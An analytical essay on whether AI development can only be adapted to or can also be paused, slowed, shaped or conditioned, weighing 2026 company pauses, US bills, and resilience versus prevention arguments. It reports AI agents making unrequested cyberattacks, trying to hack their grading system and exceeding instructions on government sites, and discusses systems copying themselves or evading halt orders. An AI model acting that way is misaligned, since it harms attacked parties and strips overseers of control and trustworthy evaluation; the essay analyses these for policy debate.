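A government can make an AI company publish its failures, or pay for the damage its agents do, only if it has some power over the company. Some people doubt that anyone has much, because they expect AI to advance whatever societies decide. Their argument is short:

1. No actor can stop the development of dangerous AI.
2. Societies have to adapt to what nobody can stop.
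3. So effort belongs in resilience.

Few people argue without qualification that adaptation is the only response left to dangerous AI development. Wojciech Zaremba's remark that there is no way to align fire comes close, but he also funds research on safer models. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, largely accepts that AI development cannot be stopped, but he rejects the conclusion that only adaptation is left. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for a law that would limit its speed.

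### Four ways to act on a technology

The argument that we can only adapt works well for earthquakes. Nobody can prevent, postpone or weaken an earthquake, so we strengthen buildings.

AI development depends on developers' decisions, so adapting to it is not the only option. It can also be stopped, slowed, shaped or made subject to conditions. Stopping means that nobody builds a certain system, either permanently or until someone shows that it is safe. Slowing means that the system arrives later. Shaping changes what developers build, for example by moving money from larger models to research on how models work. Attaching conditions means that a developer may continue only after meeting a requirement, such as letting outsiders test the model.

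The first premise is only that no actor can stop AI development. To conclude that adaptation is the only response left, the argument needs a much stronger premise, that nobody can slow, shape or attach conditions to AI development either. "No actor" is also ambiguous, since it could mean no single actor or no group of actors working together. No single voter can decide an election, but the voters together do. Similarly, OpenAI can't stop a Chinese company from training a model, but the American and Chinese governments might be able to restrain both companies.

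Even if a capability is certain to spread, its arrival date matters. Suppose a group of hospitals needs 18 months to repair its software, and AI models that can break into it will be widely available in 12. If attacks cost £10 million a month until the repairs are finished, the hospitals lose £60 million. Delaying the models by three months cuts the loss to £30 million. If the hospitals don't use the extra three months for repairs, they still lose £60 million, only later. Slowing AI is therefore worth more to a society that is also preparing for it, which is a reason to do both.

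### Pauses, a withdrawal and some bills

Several events in 2026 test the first premise. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI startup Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they also tried to hack into the system grading them.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety.

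A second pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported it a day after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI later resumed training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new safeguards, including running frontier training without live internet access.

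OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These decisions show that a leading company can interrupt its own work, but they are weaker evidence that it will do so when it has a lot to lose. Neither pause lasted more than about two weeks. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so it may have had less to lose than usual by pausing training. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals, but Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult.

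The clearest case of compulsion came on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework, with government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice. The withdrawal shows that a government can cut off access to a model within days, but it is much weaker evidence that a government can stop a company from developing the next one.

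Some proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures, however, would not take effect for 18 months.

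These three mostly attach conditions to AI development, though the SAFE AI Act would also allow slowing it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would instead outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. None of the four is law, so they show what some legislators want but little about what the government will do.

President Trump has said that the US won't be "putting on brakes". But in September he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, and Amodei reports that a White House accord has since recommended steps such as placing independent evaluators in AI companies.

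### A lead of a few months

The best evidence for the first premise is that when one company restrains itself, others may carry on. Some publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If these are only months behind the leading models, a dangerous capability that one company withholds will soon be available elsewhere. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw models that it ran for its customers, but no government could recall every copy of a model that people had already downloaded.

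Bernardi and colleagues reported that the cost of matching GPT-3 fell about tenfold in two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today could be matched for $100 million in two years and $10 million in four. A regulator that watches only the biggest spenders would have to keep lowering its spending threshold.

Many proposed treaties rely on monitoring computing power, which may also miss some developers. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for such agreements, since smaller, unmonitored computing clusters might soon be enough to train such models. Another user replied that the disclosure covered only most of the models, so the most capable ones may have used more. In that case, a treaty could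 still detect the leading developers but miss those behind them.

International competition is a weaker objection to a modest slowdown than it sounds. Trump argued against slowing AI development because the US is "leading China by a lot". But if American companies are six months ahead and spend three extra months on safety, they will still be three months ahead. A longer delay would need Chinese cooperation, and agreeing to limits would take much more than sharing information about dangers.

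Companies have begun to discuss how they might slow down together. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each company would adopt common limits and promise not to cross the next one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. One suggested measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model captures patterns in text after the first stage of training. It doesn't reflect what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, such as how to write code. If loss were the only limit, a company could comply while making its agents much more capable, which is presumably why the proposal includes other measurements.

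OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a condition on development that would fill some of that gap. Developers would have to document the risks before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. So far, OpenAI has only proposed this condition, for itself and others.

The first premise is plausible if it means that nobody can keep a given capability from everyone for long. But the conclusion follows only if the premise means that nobody can affect when the most advanced models arrive or what their developers must do first, and that claim is false.

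### The case for resilience first

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton make an argument that doesn't depend on the strong claim that dangerous AI development is inevitable. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies greatly but were not like a separate species. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that "nonproliferation" (keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands) relies on a single chokepoint, so it would fail everywhere at once if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

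Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Enriched uranium is physically hard to get, yet controlling it has taken a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The techniques for building AI are well known. They think that if restrictions can delay access by only a few months, the priority should be preparing for what comes next.

Their main example is software that finds security flaws. Automated tools have done this far better than unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to the systems they were testing. In biology, a would-be attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and know how to do the work. Governments can make each step harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whichever model the attacker used.

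Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the earlier transition was rough. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they accept that restricting access may help in the short run by giving defenders time. Their position is therefore more moderate than "adapt because nothing else works", and it fits the hospital example.

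Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that "resilience does not impose costs on AI companies", which critics of resilience would call the problem. They expect governments to provide funding, but most of their case would still hold if a levy on AI companies provided it, because their argument is about which defences work rather than who should pay for them.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and said it "must become central". They agree that slowing change can buy valuable time. But they turn the charge of preserving the status quo against the other side, arguing that people who treat existing professions and organisations as fixed can end up blocking useful things, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. This is a fair warning about rules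 on how people use AI. It has less force against rules on how companies train AI, because those rules needn't protect any existing profession.

### The case for prevention first

When researchers asked Joseph Miller, who directs the campaign group PauseAI UK, and others how people could become more resilient to AI, Miller (2026) replied by arguing for testing the models. He begins with a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI. Nobody at the company wanted this. Companies have had strong reasons to stop such failures, including lawsuits and bad publicity, but they still can't do so reliably. Miller infers that they won't reliably control far more capable systems either.

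The inference is partly reasonable, because in both cases developers train a system and then find out how it behaves. But a chatbot that responds terribly to a distressed child isn't pursuing a plan to escape control, so the case is better evidence that developers lack understanding of their systems than that a catastrophe is likely. Miller also cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,000 AI researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of human extinction at 5 per cent. That figure measures how worried the researchers were rather than the true probability.

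Miller runs a group named after a pause, but his proposal is more modest. He wants companies to submit their most advanced models to a government institute early enough to be tested before release, because testing afterwards is "an audit of damage already done". Google and other companies agreed in 2024 to give safety institutes access before release, but Miller says that Google gave Britain's institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only once the public had it. Google said it had honoured its commitments.

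People who want to ban superintelligence think that placing conditions on its development may not be enough. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a system more capable than any human, no test result would make it safe to build. The strength of their case depends on how bad the worst outcome is and whether anyone could undo it. A ban would be difficult in practice because it has to hold in every country able to build such a system.

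In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace argued against dismissing proposals to slow AI, well before they reached Congress. At the time, people worried about AI mostly hoped to design a safe version first. Grace pointed out that the world restrains valuable technologies all the time, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. Biologists organised a moratorium on some early genetic experiments and then agreed on guidelines. Restraint isn't always wise, however. Grace gives the example of American regulators, who blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

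These cases refute the idea that societies must build whatever is profitable. They are less useful for predicting what will happen with AI, because few companies or armies have as much to gain from cloning people as they think they have from AI. Grace's better point is that people tend to mistakenly dismiss a delay of, say, three months because it isn't permanent, or a rule because it misses some dangerous projects.

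By September 2026 the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, but he now thinks an extra year or two would be very useful.

### Does prevention concentrate power?

Kapoor and Narayanan's most serious objection to prevention is that it would expand government power. To keep people from getting capable models, a state would eventually have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, and perhaps control where researchers travel. Officials would ask for more power when the next powerful technology arrived. In the 1990s, the US government investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software and tried to get access to everyone's private messages. It later backed down, and encryption made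 online banking possible.

They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal government. This test helps distinguish the June 2026 order from the bills in Congress. The order burdened a company whose customers might misuse its models, and it relied on executive power. By November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A bill passed by Congress would still restrict companies before any harm occurred, but it would be subject to debate, amendment and repeal. Someone who fears arbitrary power has a reason to prefer the bills to more orders like the one in June.

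Kapoor and Narayanan's second criterion also assumes that harm comes from someone misusing the tool. That's true when a criminal writes phishing emails with a chatbot. But nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so the developer was most directly responsible. The objection that prevention punishes toolmakers for other people's crimes therefore doesn't apply to loss of control.

Leaving development alone doesn't disperse power either, since a few companies then decide how fast to go. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei had compared outside evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors work because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator is in a weaker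 position when their access depends on the company and they could earn several times as much by joining it. He also thinks Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which he believes is winning the race.

Amodei answers part of this objection in his November essay by asking for legislation. Karpf could reply that a leading company will favour rules it already follows. That gives legislators a reason to write the rules themselves, though the rules the company favours could still be good.

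Defenders of resilience also have a good answer to Miller. A British institute can test a model that Google submits, but it can't delay one that a foreign developer puts online. Screening DNA orders would help against both models. Miller could reply that a hospital can't prepare for a capability nobody has noticed, so testing would also make resilience more effective.

Supporters of resilience and supporters of slowing AI development can't easily dismiss each other's plans as unrealistic. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs funding from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government has been bad at. Grace complained that people who accept enormous difficulties in one approach to AI safety treat the difficulties of slowing down as enough reason to reject it. The same standard should apply to a resilience plan that requires securing every school and hospital.

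### Harms that allow recovery

A society can rely on resilience only to the extent that it could recover from the harm. A hospital can usually recover from a cyberattack because staff can return to paper, restore the records from backups and repair the flaw, although patients may die in the meantime. Recovery is harder if the attack also disables the systems needed for repair. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He may be wrong about the timing, but if this happened, a hospital's backups would help much less while every network remained unsafe.

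Mass job loss would probably happen more slowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes mass unemployment as a risk that accumulates rather than one that strikes decisively. Governments would have time to pay people, create jobs and tax the companies that gained. But an economy can recover even if some workers never do, so much of the harm might not show up in national figures. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, suggest that workers who lose their jobs gradually may see it as their own failure to learn new skills, which is what critics of responsibilization would expect.

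Job loss could also make other dangers harder to handle. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely or reduces our ability to respond to it. Sterri and Skjelbred describe several ways mass unemployment could do this. Skilled people without work might be more willing to misuse AI, voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and tensions between countries might rise.

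Loss of control is different because recovery requires someone who can still correct the system. A small loss of control can be reversible. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI has since described a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But people can't rely on a halt order if the system has copied itself elsewhere or can prevent them from giving one. If recovery is impossible, preparing for the aftermath doesn't reduce the loss, so by the earlier break-even calculation it can't make up for any increase in the chance of the harm.

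That makes the speed of AI progress a key question. Amodei says that progress has sped up drastically since about summer 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research by themselves, and in their first results expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Both could be right, since AI can greatly speed up researchers' work without being able to replace them. If Amodei is right about the pace, though, a society has fewer chances to learn from small failures before it faces a large one.

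### Should small accidents happen?

Small failures may help by persuading people to act. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes several ways humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. In one, people ban the research that would produce it. As Sterri and Skjelbred explain the argument, the public is unlikely to support such a ban without seeing AI do harm. Safety work that prevents minor accidents removes these warnings, so it could make a ban less likely and a final catastrophe more likely. Cappelen and colleagues suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

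The argument holds if accidents are likely enough to lead to a ban, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a serious accident has a 50 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a one in five chance of leading to a ban. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent without a ban and zero with one, so the overall chance is 9 per cent. If safety work cuts the chance of the accident to 20 per cent and does nothing else, the overall chance of catastrophe rises to 9.6 per cent because a ban becomes less likely.

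However, safety work probably also lowers the chance of catastrophe if there is no ban. If it lowers that chance from 10 per cent to below about 9.4 per cent, it reduces the overall risk. If accidents led to bans four times in five, it would have to lower the chance to below about 7.1 per cent. These calculations leave out the people the accident itself would hurt.

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to put people at greater risk of serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that this plan would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch they can fix, while a very large one might come too late. There might be no warning at all if a dangerous system behaved well until it was powerful enough not to need to.

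Sterri and Skjelbred's own alternative has similar problems. They would use anger about lost jobs to build a labour movement for a ban, and suggest that in the short run this might mean speeding up automation and opposing measures that soften it, such as labour protections or a universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", they write. Critics accuse resilience policy of making people bear a harm so that nobody has to deal with its source. This plan would also make workers bear a harm, though its purpose is to get the source dealt with. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the plan is ethically dubious and could undermine itself if the public found out about it, a risk that publishing it increases.

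The Hugging Face incident suggests that a warning can have an effect without doing much damage. By Amodei's account, the economic loss was minimal, but the incident helped convince him that the whole industry should slow down, and OpenAI cited the incident when it paused. Investigators had worked out what the agents did, so people could learn from it. Similarly, a gauge in the river town can show that the water nearly reached the houses, even if no one was flooded. Trump still thinks fears about AI are overblown, so a near miss may persuade the people who build AI more easily than those who could regulate it. Requiring companies to report near misses would at least give legislators the same evidence without anyone letting an accident happen.
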